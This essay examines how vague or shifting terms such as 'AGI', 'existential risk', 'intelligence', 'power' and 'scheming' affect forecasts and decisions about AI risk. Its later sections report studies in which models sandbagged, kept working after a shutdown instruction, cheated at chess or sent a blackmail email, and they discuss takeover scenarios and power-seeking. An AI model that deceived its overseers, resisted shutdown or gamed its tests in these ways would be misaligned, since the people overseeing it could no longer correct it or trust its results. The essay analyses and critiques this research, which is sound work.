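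A bet needs a more precisely defined event than a precaution does. The two sides settle a bet by deciding whether the event fits the description they agreed on, and each has an interest in reading that description in its own favour. A precaution protects people from the harm itself, so a flood barrier still keeps water out if people disagree about whether the high water counts as a flood.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a clear catastrophe and a 25 percent chance of a borderline one. A ticket that pays 100 if a catastrophe happens costs 30. It is worth 20 on average if the referee rejects all borderline cases and 45 if he accepts them, so whether to buy it depends on how he will rule. Now suppose that the clear catastrophes would cost 1,000 on average and the borderline ones 100, and that a precaution costing 60 would halve either loss. Its benefit is 100 without the borderline cases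 and 112.5 with them, so it is worth buying either way. The borderline cases make little difference to the precaution because each involves a relatively small loss. They would matter more if they were borderline for a reason other than the size of the loss, as the tyranny is.

Like the bet, many arrangements depend on being able to tell whether an event has happened. Insurers that pay a fixed sum after a "major storm" need a definition that passes the clarity test, and so does anyone who scores forecasters on their record. A precaution may need one too if it starts only when some event happens. A government that promises to halt AI development "when AGI arrives" must be able to tell when that is, which is one reason some proposals use limits on computing power instead. A government can pay for safety research now without defining AGI that precisely.

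A question can also pass the test without defining the event directly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A clairvoyant could answer that by counting votes, but the question is now partly about the panel's future opinions. That would be enough to settle a bet. Somebody who wants to know how much such machines could do still needs the description given to the panel. It was demanding, requiring an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

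### How far forecasts move with the wording

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to replace people. It asked some participants about *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about *full automation of labour*, the point at which people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

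Researchers gave very different dates for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation, though the two sound like almost the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for the 2023 edition. Their combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation. AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account of the survey in the Hungarian business press, the new dates were 2042 and 2098, which narrowed the gap from 69 years to 56.

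The researchers' combined answers put full automation decades after high-level machine intelligence, and a difference in meaning can't easily explain this gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict himself. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

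The answers differ partly because the respondents are uncertain, which makes their answers easy to change. Both milestones are defined fairly precisely for this subject, and defining them more precisely would not necessarily bring the answers closer together. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the surveys ask questions in several ways because the phrasing affects the answers. Some participants are given a probability, such as 50 percent, and estimate the year by which the milestone will have that chance of being feasible, while others are given a year and estimate the probability.

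The gap looks smaller when we ask how it would affect a decision. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the chance of machines doing every task reached 50 percent in 2047, while the chance of full automation reached 20 percent in 2051. Around the middle of the century, the two wordings therefore differ by a factor of about two and a half. A measure worth taking at any probability above 10 percent by 2051 is justified under either wording, but one with a threshold of 35 percent is justified only under the "every task" wording. Comparing 2047 with 2116 exaggerates the disagreement for many decisions, although the difference matters a great deal to someone choosing between a thirty-year programme and a ninety-year one.

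On the survey's best-known question, the median respondent in the edition published in 2026 gave a 10 percent chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median in 2023 was 5 percent. Nobody can tell from the combined figure how much of the 10 percent was for extinction. This makes no difference for some measures, such as research on keeping AI systems under human control, which would be aimed at both outcomes. A remote shelter stocked for survivors might prevent extinction, but it would do little about a loss of power, so its builders would need separate figures.

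The answers also depended on how the question was worded. In the 2023 edition, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 percent. Under any of the wordings, most respondents' estimates would probably justify a measure that is worth taking once the risk reaches 1 percent. The sample also has weaknesses. Only about 10 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to the latest survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which the survey drew its sample.

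### Rival definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI differ more than these two survey milestones do. Some concern how well a system performs, others its effect on the labour market, and others how quickly it learns. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares five families of definition by applying them to the claim that the AI systems of the time were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim to represent a common argument, without attributing it to anyone.

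Whether the claim held depended on the definition. It could hold under a definition based on performance, if one accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. It failed under a *psychometric* definition, which uses the range of abilities that psychologists test in people, because the systems had serious deficits in long-term memory. It also failed under Google DeepMind's levels, which placed the leading language models at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and the claim failed under his definition too. The best entry in a 2025 competition had solved 24 percent of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. An economic definition could not settle the claim without evidence about how many workers the systems could replace.

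Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and scored them alone, using sources published in 2024 and 2025. AI systems have improved considerably since then, so some of these verdicts may already have changed. The performance definition and the psychometric one both use a "well-educated adult" as the standard, but they give opposite results. The first requires a system to beat such a person on a selection of tasks, while the second requires it to match the person's whole range of abilities. The phrase "better than a human" also doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much effort each side may put in.

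Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, explains why these differences matter more now. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead its abilities are uneven: some are far above human level and others lag behind. Years could pass between a system meeting the easiest definition and one meeting the hardest. Some respected people already claim that AGI has arrived, while others expect it to take another decade or more.

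Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which one can point at from far away without knowing where its edges are. People used "AGI" this way in the early 2000s, when computers could each do one narrow thing, such as reading postcodes. Every definition of AGI was then well beyond existing machines, so advice to prepare for it over the coming decades meant much the same thing under all of them. Today's systems are inside the cloud, satisfying some definitions but not others, so advice to wait until AGI arrives could mean acting last year or in 2045.

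She thinks "superintelligence" is just as fuzzy but still distant enough to be useful. This fits the test across sharpenings, since what matters is whether a word's different readings lead to different choices. A word can therefore become too vague for a decision without any change in its meaning, because the world has moved closer to its borderline cases.

Toner recommends that anyone predicting a sudden change name the milestone that would cause it. The milestone might be AI that does all the research needed to build better AI, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A government worried about the first might require laboratories to report how much of their research AI does, while one worried about the second might monitor automated factories and power plants. A government warned only about "AGI" would not know what to monitor.

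In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "AGI" makes researchers seem to share a goal when they disagree about what to build. They recommend setting several specific goals instead. Their argument is persuasive for a laboratory choosing its next project, because a machine that learns efficiently and a machine that replaces office workers may require different research. It is weaker against someone who wants to protect people from both machines, because one warning can cover several dangers if the same measure would help against all of them.

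Aguilera Briones argues that contracts and regulations that depend on the arrival of AGI can't operate until someone has defined AGI, but that research into the behaviour and risks of AI systems can proceed without the label. In Howard's terms, only the contracts and regulations need to pass the clarity test.

### Counting species

Biologists have had a similar problem for much longer. Under one well-known concept, two populations belong to the same species if their members can interbreed. Under a *phylogenetic* concept, a species is roughly the smallest group with a shared ancestry and a trait that distinguishes it from other groups. Biologists who use the second concept often count several species where those who use the first count one.

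*The Impact of Species Concept on Biodiversity Studies* (Agapow et al., 2004) compared published cases in which biologists had classified the same organisms under a phylogenetic species concept and under another concept. The phylogenetic surveys contained 48 percent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. Reclassification alone could therefore increase the number of endangered species, because a species with a smaller population is usually considered more endangered.

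Suppose that a forest contains 900 monkeys and that the law protects any species with fewer than 500 members. If the phylogenetic species concept divides the monkeys into two species of 450, the law protects them all. If another concept counts them as one species, the law doesn't protect them. The choice of concept doesn't affect a plan to stop a road that would destroy the whole forest, since the road would kill the same 900 monkeys either way. But it can matter for a plan to save only half the forest, which might lose an entire species under the phylogenetic concept and only reduce one under the other.

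Conservationists protected forests without first agreeing on a definition of "species", but they need one when they divide a budget by species or write a legal limit on population size. The disagreement is also partly about whether to protect the number of animals, their genetic variety or the survival of each distinct lineage, so more data about the monkeys will not settle it.

### Specific and strategic warnings of attack

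A prediction can be too general to act on even when it isn't vague. "Terrorists will attack an American railway station this year" would probably pass the clarity test if "attack" were defined a little more precisely, but it gives the police little help in deciding where to send officers.

The action threshold shows why, because the generality of a warning changes e, the share of the expected loss that a measure removes. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, for an expected loss of 100, and guards at the right station would prevent 80 percent of it. If the warning names the station, posting guards there is worth 80. If the target could equally be any of a thousand stations, guards at one of them are worth only 0.08. The more specific warning makes the guards worthwhile even though the attack is no more likely. But training all railway staff to recognise a bomb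 works at every station, so it might remove 10 percent of the loss and be worth 10 with either warning.

Erik Dahl, a former American naval intelligence officer, studied the difference between general and precise warnings in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He found that general, or *strategic*, warnings were fairly common before attacks that succeeded. Defenders who prevented attacks usually had precise information about a particular plot and leaders willing to act on it. His account differs from the usual explanation for surprise attacks, which is that analysts failed to put together the right information they had, or lacked imagination.

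In late 1941 American commanders knew that war with Japan was likely, but they did not know that the Japanese fleet would strike Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Six months later, American codebreakers worked out that the next target was Midway, a small atoll in the Pacific, and roughly when the attack would come. Admiral Nimitz could send his few aircraft carriers to wait for the Japanese there. He would not have known where to put them if he had been warned only that Japan would attack somewhere in the Pacific.

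Dahl's finding is about stopping an attack that someone has already planned, which requires a great deal of detail. Strategic warnings can still be useful. For example, airlines can fit stronger cockpit doors without knowing which flight hijackers will choose. Historians who study foiled plots will find it hard to count the attacks these doors prevented, because a would-be hijacker who gives up early leaves little evidence. The record of foiled plots therefore probably understates what people can do with a general warning.

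Warnings about superintelligent AI are strategic in this sense. They do not identify the system, the laboratory or the year, so an official could not use them to decide which computer to switch off. They could still support measures that work across many cases, such as stronger security at all the leading laboratories, if the probability is above the threshold for those measures.

The colour-coded alert system that the United States introduced in 2002 did not help most households decide what to do. It had five levels, from green for a low risk of terrorism to red for a severe one. The government never lowered the national level below yellow, the middle colour, and raised it to orange several times, often without saying publicly what sort of attack it expected or where. Police forces could respond to an orange alert by putting more officers on duty, at some expense, but a family had no obvious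 reason to act differently than it would on a yellow day.

In August 2004 officials used the same system differently, raising the alert for the financial sector in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington and naming particular buildings. Guards could then search vehicles near those buildings, and employees could decide whether to go to work. Much of the information behind the alert later turned out to be several years old. The detail made the warning easier to act on but did not guarantee that the threat was current.

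The Department of Homeland Security dropped its colour-coded terrorism alerts in 2011. Officials would now issue an alert only for a credible threat, describe it as fully as they could, recommend what people should do and give a date on which the alert would expire. This suited households and station managers much better. But the standard was so demanding that the department issued no alerts in the next four years, although officials were still worried about terrorism generally. At the end of 2015 it added a second kind of notice, the bulletin, to describe broad trends when it had no specific plot to report.

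## When a key word changes meaning within the argument

An argument *equivocates* when it seems valid only because a word changes meaning between its premises. Suppose someone reasons that the law bars mines from employing children, that every miner is somebody's child, and that every mine therefore breaks the law. Both premises are true, but "child" means a young person in the first premise and a son or daughter in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

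"Child" is also vague, but its vagueness does much less damage. A campaigner can argue that no child should work in a mine, that a six-year-old is a child, and that therefore no six-year-old should. Nobody can say exactly when childhood ends, but the argument works whether he sets the limit at twelve or eighteen, as long as he uses the same age both times. The argument about the law-breaking mines fails on either meaning of the word. If "child" means a young person throughout, most miners aren't children, and if it means a son or daughter throughout, no such law exists.

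A reader can test an argument about AI in the same way, by choosing one meaning of the key word, checking whether every premise is true under it, and then repeating this for the other meanings. If no single meaning makes all the premises true, the argument fails, and more evidence for each premise under a different meaning won't change that.

### "Existential", "extreme" and "catastrophic"

People on both sides of the AI debate use "existential", "extreme" and "catastrophic" risk interchangeably, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns about AI, seems to treat all three as synonyms in a single article. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere who criticises the focus on such warnings, switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". The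 paper gives examples but doesn't count cases, so it doesn't show how common the habit is.

Loose usage leads to a wrong decision when someone takes a probability from one meaning of a word and a loss from another. In the invented committee case, halving the expected loss was worth 15 on the narrow reading of "catastrophe" and 40 on the wide one, so a measure costing 50 was not worth buying on either. But someone who combines the wide reading's probability with the narrow reading's loss will value the measure at 0.5 × 0.10 × 3,000 = 150 and buy it. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by combining the narrow probability with the wide loss, which gives 0.5 × 0.01 × 800 = 4 and makes a measure costing 10 look wasteful, although it is worth buying on both readings.

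Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" only for human extinction. This would keep the term's meaning from shifting within an argument, but it would exclude permanent tyranny and the permanent collapse of civilisation, which philosophers such as Toby Ord include. A forecaster can avoid both problems by giving a separate probability for each outcome.

"AI" can change its meaning too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and observed that the subject quickly moved from AI to AGI when authors brought up consciousness or sentience. These writers often took for granted that machines would acquire such mental states. Anyone who argues from the abilities of existing programs to the behaviour of conscious machines has to show how one would lead to the other. Many warnings avoid this problem because they concern what a machine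 could do, not whether it is conscious.

### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument for AI risk of equivocating on "intelligence". They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
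3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it after the perpendicular axes of a graph, with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. A brilliant machine could, for example, have no goal except making paperclips.

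Müller and Cannon accept both premises on what they consider the charitable reading of each. They take the premise about control to concern *general intelligence*, meaning abilities like a human's but greater, and the orthogonality thesis to concern *instrumental intelligence*, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. They then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises.

| Reading used in both premises | Would the AI be out of human control? | Could it have any goal? |
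|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Plausible | Doubtful, because it could reconsider its goals |
| Instrumental intelligence | Doubtful, because it might not see beyond its task | Plausible |

The general reading runs into a problem because people can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might one day ask whether it was worth doing. A machine that thinks far better than humans should be able to ask the same question, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume that it would keep its original goal.

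A program can be superhuman at a task without being dangerous, which is a problem for the instrumental reading. Programs that play Go better than any person have no information about the world outside the board. To threaten anyone, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they find no principled reason to allow the first kind of thought but rule out the second.

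### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he goes through four ways in which a superintelligent machine might end up pursuing a harmful goal despite being so clever:

- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence by definition can do what people can.
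- It might be able to reflect on them but never do so. He thinks it would sometimes reflect, though how often may depend on its design.
- It might reflect and decide to keep its goals. He thinks this would nearly always happen.
- It might change its goals and fail to act on the new ones. He rules this out too, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts towards.

His main argument concerns the decision to keep a goal. Suppose a machine built to maximise paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. But it would give up its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. For example, a more powerful machine might promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first machine changed its goal, and threaten to destroy every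 paperclip it found if the first machine didn't.

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in Müller and Cannon's argument. They complain that defenders of the standard argument make ethical thoughts "not accessible" to the Go-playing machine. This could mean that the machine can't consider such a thought, or that it can't come to believe it. A superintelligent machine could consider any thought a person can, but its greater intelligence makes it less likely to believe false ones. Suppose the thought is "killing all humans has negative utility". If "utility" means games of Go won, and killing everyone would not affect the number of wins, the machine will correctly reject the thought as false. If the thought means that killing everyone would reduce the world's happiness, the machine can agree and carry on, because happiness is not its goal.

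This reply depends on a contested view of ethics. Häggström concedes that most of it would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that his defence is slightly circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

He treats the matter as one more uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that all three conditions are true, and otherwise puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. If true morality would protect us, the risk falls to 7 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, that person would have to be more than 90 percent sure that all three conditions are true. But true morality might not protect us. Bostrom has described a case in which it requires as much pleasure as possible, so a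 machine that obeyed it would turn all available matter, including human brains, into something that feels more pleasure.

### What remains of the charge

Müller and Cannon answered similar objections from readers in the LessWrong discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* They conceded that they had meant "definitely out of human control", and that the argument may not require such a strong claim. One reader objected that reflection on goals need not lead towards human morality. Müller and Cannon replied that one might say they were assuming the results would not be random. The reader answered that machines could reliably reach a hostile conclusion, for example that humans are evil for enslaving machines.

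In the same discussion, they restated their doubt by asking whether one superintelligent system can both be out of human control and have any goal whatsoever. This question is better than the original, and it can be asked without the word "intelligence". It concerns whether a machine flexible enough to escape control would also tend to abandon a harmful goal.

The charge of equivocation seems to fail because one definition of intelligence works in both premises. Müller and Cannon quote the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A machine that meets this definition must be able to do more than play Go, but it doesn't have to question its goals. Someone can still doubt that such a machine would keep a harmful goal, but they are then disputing the orthogonality thesis and can't dismiss the argument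 as equivocation.

The orthogonality thesis is ambiguous in another way. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that nearly all combinations of high intelligence and motivation are possible from the claim that all combinations are about equally likely. The first claim is much easier to defend, but it gives no probability. Anyone who defends it and then concludes that a superintelligence would *probably* have harmful goals has equivocated. To estimate that probability, they need evidence about which goals engineers' methods produce.

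Müller and Cannon still think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating. A government could therefore accept their criticism and still fund research on preventing disasters from badly designed AI.

### "Goal-directed"

Katja Grace raises a similar problem with the term "goal-directed" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). People who warn about AI often argue that companies will build goal-directed systems because they are useful, and that goal-directed systems with slightly wrong goals would try to seize control of everything. Grace asks whether the kind of goal-directedness that companies will pay for is the kind that leads to seizing control.

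One exact meaning is *utility maximisation*. A utility maximiser gives every outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. For many possible scores, it would have a reason to control any resource that could raise the expected score even slightly. If the score measures how close a room is to 20 °C, the maximiser might insulate the house, then fund research into better heating, and eventually build a large mining company to pay for that research.

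A system can also push towards an outcome without looking for every possible way to achieve it, as a thermostat does. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. It would not invent strange new ways to tidy, and nothing in it would make it rebuild itself into a maximiser. She calls such systems *weak pseudo-agents*.

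If "goal-directed" means utility maximisation throughout the argument, the premise about harmful goals is plausible, but the premise about usefulness is weaker. Customers want a system that works out how to achieve an objective, but not one that wrecks other things on the way. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If "goal-directed" means weak pseudo-agency throughout, companies will certainly want such systems, but there is little reason to expect a struggle for control.

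An intermediate kind of system might still satisfy both premises, because goal-directedness comes in degrees. Companies might also sell systems that are more goal-directed than is good for everyone, since some of the harm would fall on people who aren't their customers. Grace points out that nobody has measured how strongly economic pressure pushes towards maximisation, or how goal-directed a system must be to cause a disaster. A better definition of "goal-directed" would clarify what to measure, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

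Some of Grace's evidence is also dated. In one of her scenarios for a safe future, customers mostly want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 coding agents could decide for themselves to download a software library and do so without human oversight. Customers evidently want some of this independence, which is more than Grace's tidying robot has and much less than utility maximisation requires.

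### "Power"

The argument for *instrumental convergence* is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI agents with many different goals would seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes two claims in this argument. *Goal Realization* is the claim that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, and *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that agents will pursue power. The money in a bank would help nearly everyone achieve something, but most people also care about their freedom, their reputation and the people they might hurt, so they don't rob banks. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to sacrifice some of them for power. Anyone who predicts a takeover has to show both that power would be useful to AI agents and that they would be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

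A paperclip maximiser would accept that trade-off because it has only one goal. So the inference from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is much safer for utility maximisers than for agents in general. Anyone who applies it to agents in general is relying on the unexamined sense of "goal-directed" that Grace questioned.

The meaning of "power" raises a further difficulty. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to define power-seeking and instrumental convergence formally. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but concludes that the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give unless we already know something about the agent's final goals.

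Suppose that control of a port would let an agent bring about outcome A or B, while control of a television network would let it bring about B or C. An agent that wants A should take the port, and one that wants C should take the network, so we can't tell from the prediction "it will seek power" which one to guard. Control of the whole country would make A, B and C all possible, so it would serve the agent at least as well as the port or the network, whatever the agent wants.

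Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. So once "power" is defined exactly, the prediction is strongest for a machine that could plausibly take over, and weaker for one choosing among modest advantages. This is still useful to people worried about a takeover, but it doesn't show that a machine will ever have such a chance. That claim needs separate evidence, and it is one of the claims sceptics doubt most.

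### "Scheming"

Some researchers claim that AI systems already *scheme*, which they define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". If they are right, part of the warning has already come true. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find that this definition can include four separate claims: that a system has goals people don't want it to have, that it pursues them without being told to, that it knows they are unwelcome and hides them, and that it knows it is an AI and tries to influence its own training. An experiment may support only one of these claims, but readers may take "scheming" to mean all four.

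In one study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. In other tests, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then gave it a conflicting instruction to shut down. The model sometimes kept going, and the researchers reported that it was resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version of this test, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity for wavering between the two.

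They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded all the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repetitive plea for an orange. Researchers used "language" to mean grammar when they announced their results, but much of their evidence showed only that apes could produce signs.

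Summerfield and colleagues accept some findings from the studies they criticize. They agree that OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games against a strong chess program, often cheated. They object that the same study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, although these might just have been bad moves. They were reviewing the studies available in July 2025, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They think it is possible in theory, partly because badly specified training rewards can produce unwanted goals and because training text is full of human schemes.

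One can also reply that a machine doesn't need real intentions to do damage. If a model sends a blackmail email because it is playing a part, the victim still receives the email. Häggström's view that an AI's goals are whatever it acts towards supports this reply, and Summerfield and colleagues allow that describing models by how they function may be reasonable. But the cause of the behaviour matters for predicting what a model will do next. If a model blackmails someone in a contrived story, we can't infer how often it would do so in an office.

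How much this matters depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to let a model send emails unsupervised can learn something from the blackmail test, because it shows what the model can do. Someone estimating the probability that AI systems will conspire against people needs to know how often they would try without such strong encouragement.

### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, who restated the intelligence explosion argument without the word "intelligence", has a general method for telling whether a dispute is about facts or only about a word. He begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left.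 People can agree about every movement and still disagree about the answer.

The *method of elimination*, which Chalmers describes in *Verbal Disputes*, has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a claim, stated without that word, on which the two sides still disagree and which forms part of their original dispute.
3. If there is such a claim, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

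We can test whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without "murderer", people can still disagree about whether a suspect stabbed the victim, but without "planet", people arguing about Pluto may have nothing left to discuss. If the reworded claim contains another doubtful word, we can ban that one too. When each side has its own definition, we can replace the word with two labels, such as "freedom₁" and "freedom₂", and ask what the two sides still disagree about.

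The method can fail for very basic words. If a language had only one moral term, "good", its speakers could not restate a moral disagreement without it, even though the disagreement might be real. Sometimes the word itself also matters. A court applying a law about "marriage" must decide what the word covers, even if everyone agrees about the couple's circumstances.

Chalmers notes that agreement, like disagreement, can be merely verbal. Two people may both say that AI poses an "existential risk" when one means extinction and the other means a permanent loss of freedom. If they describe the risk without that phrase, they may discover that they want different precautions.

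### Russell and Mitchell on "truly intelligent" machines

On the Munk Debates podcast, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. His opponent, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, replied that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions. She said a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so its intelligence shouldn't be called superhuman. Russell answered that a powerful AI could have harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to write down everything people want as a single objective.

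Part of the disagreement between Russell and Mitchell disappears if they stop using the word "intelligent". Russell seems to use it to mean the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals. Mitchell seems to include a grasp of what people want, and perhaps a willingness to act on it. She can refuse to call the energy-burning machine intelligent, and Russell can accept her usage, without either changing their mind about whether engineers could build it.

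But some disagreement about the facts probably remains. In a 2024 interview with the newspaper *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell said that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. If we drop the word "superintelligent", she seems to be predicting that machines able to outdo people at nearly everything would also care about what people value. Russell doesn't think we can count on that. Their disagreement would then be about the machines that engineers are likely to build, and defining "superintelligent" would not settle it.

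The word "understand" has to be banned as well, because it can mean knowing what someone wants or being willing to help him get it. A con man knows what his victims want but isn't willing to help them get it. If Mitchell means only that a highly capable machine would know what people meant, Russell can agree and keep his warning. If she means that it would also do what they meant, she and Russell disagree about something researchers can begin to test. They could check whether AI systems that get better at working out people's intentions also get better at respecting those intentions when doing so lowers the score the systems were trained to raise.

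## Predictions that fit any outcome

A fortune-teller who predicts "great upheaval in the coming years" can't be proved wrong, because some upheaval always comes. The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it, and he argued that a claim is more informative the more it rules out. A dry day would contradict "It will rain here tomorrow," but no weather could contradict "It will rain here tomorrow or it won't," so the second prediction can't help anyone plan a picnic.

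Popper used falsifiability to distinguish scientific claims from other kinds. He didn't think unfalsifiable claims were meaningless or false, and he pointed out that some of them, such as the ancient idea that matter consists of atoms, later became testable. So calling a warning unfalsifiable doesn't refute it. But if no outcome could have shown the warning to be wrong, the fact that none has done so is no evidence for it.

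### Detail and probability

A more specific prediction is less likely to be true because, for any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Adding a detail to a prediction can lower its probability but never raise it, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and P(B | A) is at most 1. Suppose an engineer thinks a town has a 30 percent chance of a flood this winter. She also thinks that a flood, if it comes, has a 50 percent chance of coming in January and, whatever the month, a 40 percent chance of coming over the north bank. The prediction "a January flood over the north bank" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent.

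If the river floods in February, the detailed prediction is false, but everyone who bought sandbags because of it will be glad they did. A critic who won't listen until the engineer names a month and a bank is asking her to replace a prediction that is 30 percent likely with one that is 6 percent likely, which he can then dismiss as far-fetched.

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence published in April 2025, is deliberately specific. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, explains in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety, that vague statements are more likely to be true but that specific hypotheses are worth having even when each is unlikely. For example, the story had to give its AI systems some particular goals, and Lifland recalls giving that guess perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. In the ending its writers considered more likely,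 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. They thought that hostile AIs which already ran everything would end up killing people one way or another, and they chose the weapon to complete the story.

A storyteller can't solve the problem by picking the most likely event at every step. Lifland imagines a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary will happen, but the chance of at least one such event in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. A three-year story without surprises is therefore probably wrong, but adding a particular surprise in a particular month makes it almost certainly wrong.

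### The VAN earthquake predictions

Seismologists have argued for decades about how much a prediction must specify. The United States Geological Survey's *Can you predict earthquakes?* requires an earthquake prediction to define the date and time, the location and the magnitude. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction* adds the probability and the reason for the prediction. A forecaster who leaves out one of these can easily succeed. LibreTexts' *Earthquake Forecasting by Scientists* gives the example of someone who predicts an earthquake near Seattle in a certain two-week period without naming a magnitude. He is likely to be right because tremors too small to feel happen there so often.

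The best-known dispute of this kind began in Greece in 1981, when the physicist Panayiotis Varotsos and two colleagues, who became known as VAN from their surnames' initials, claimed that electrical signals in the ground gave warning of earthquakes. *Physics Today* printed a set of letters in 1998 under the title *Claims of Success in Using Geoelectrical Precursors to Predict Earthquakes Are Criticized*. In one of them, Stavrakakis, who directed the Athens institute that monitored Greece's earthquakes, wrote that the country has so many earthquakes that chance could explain VAN's apparent successes.

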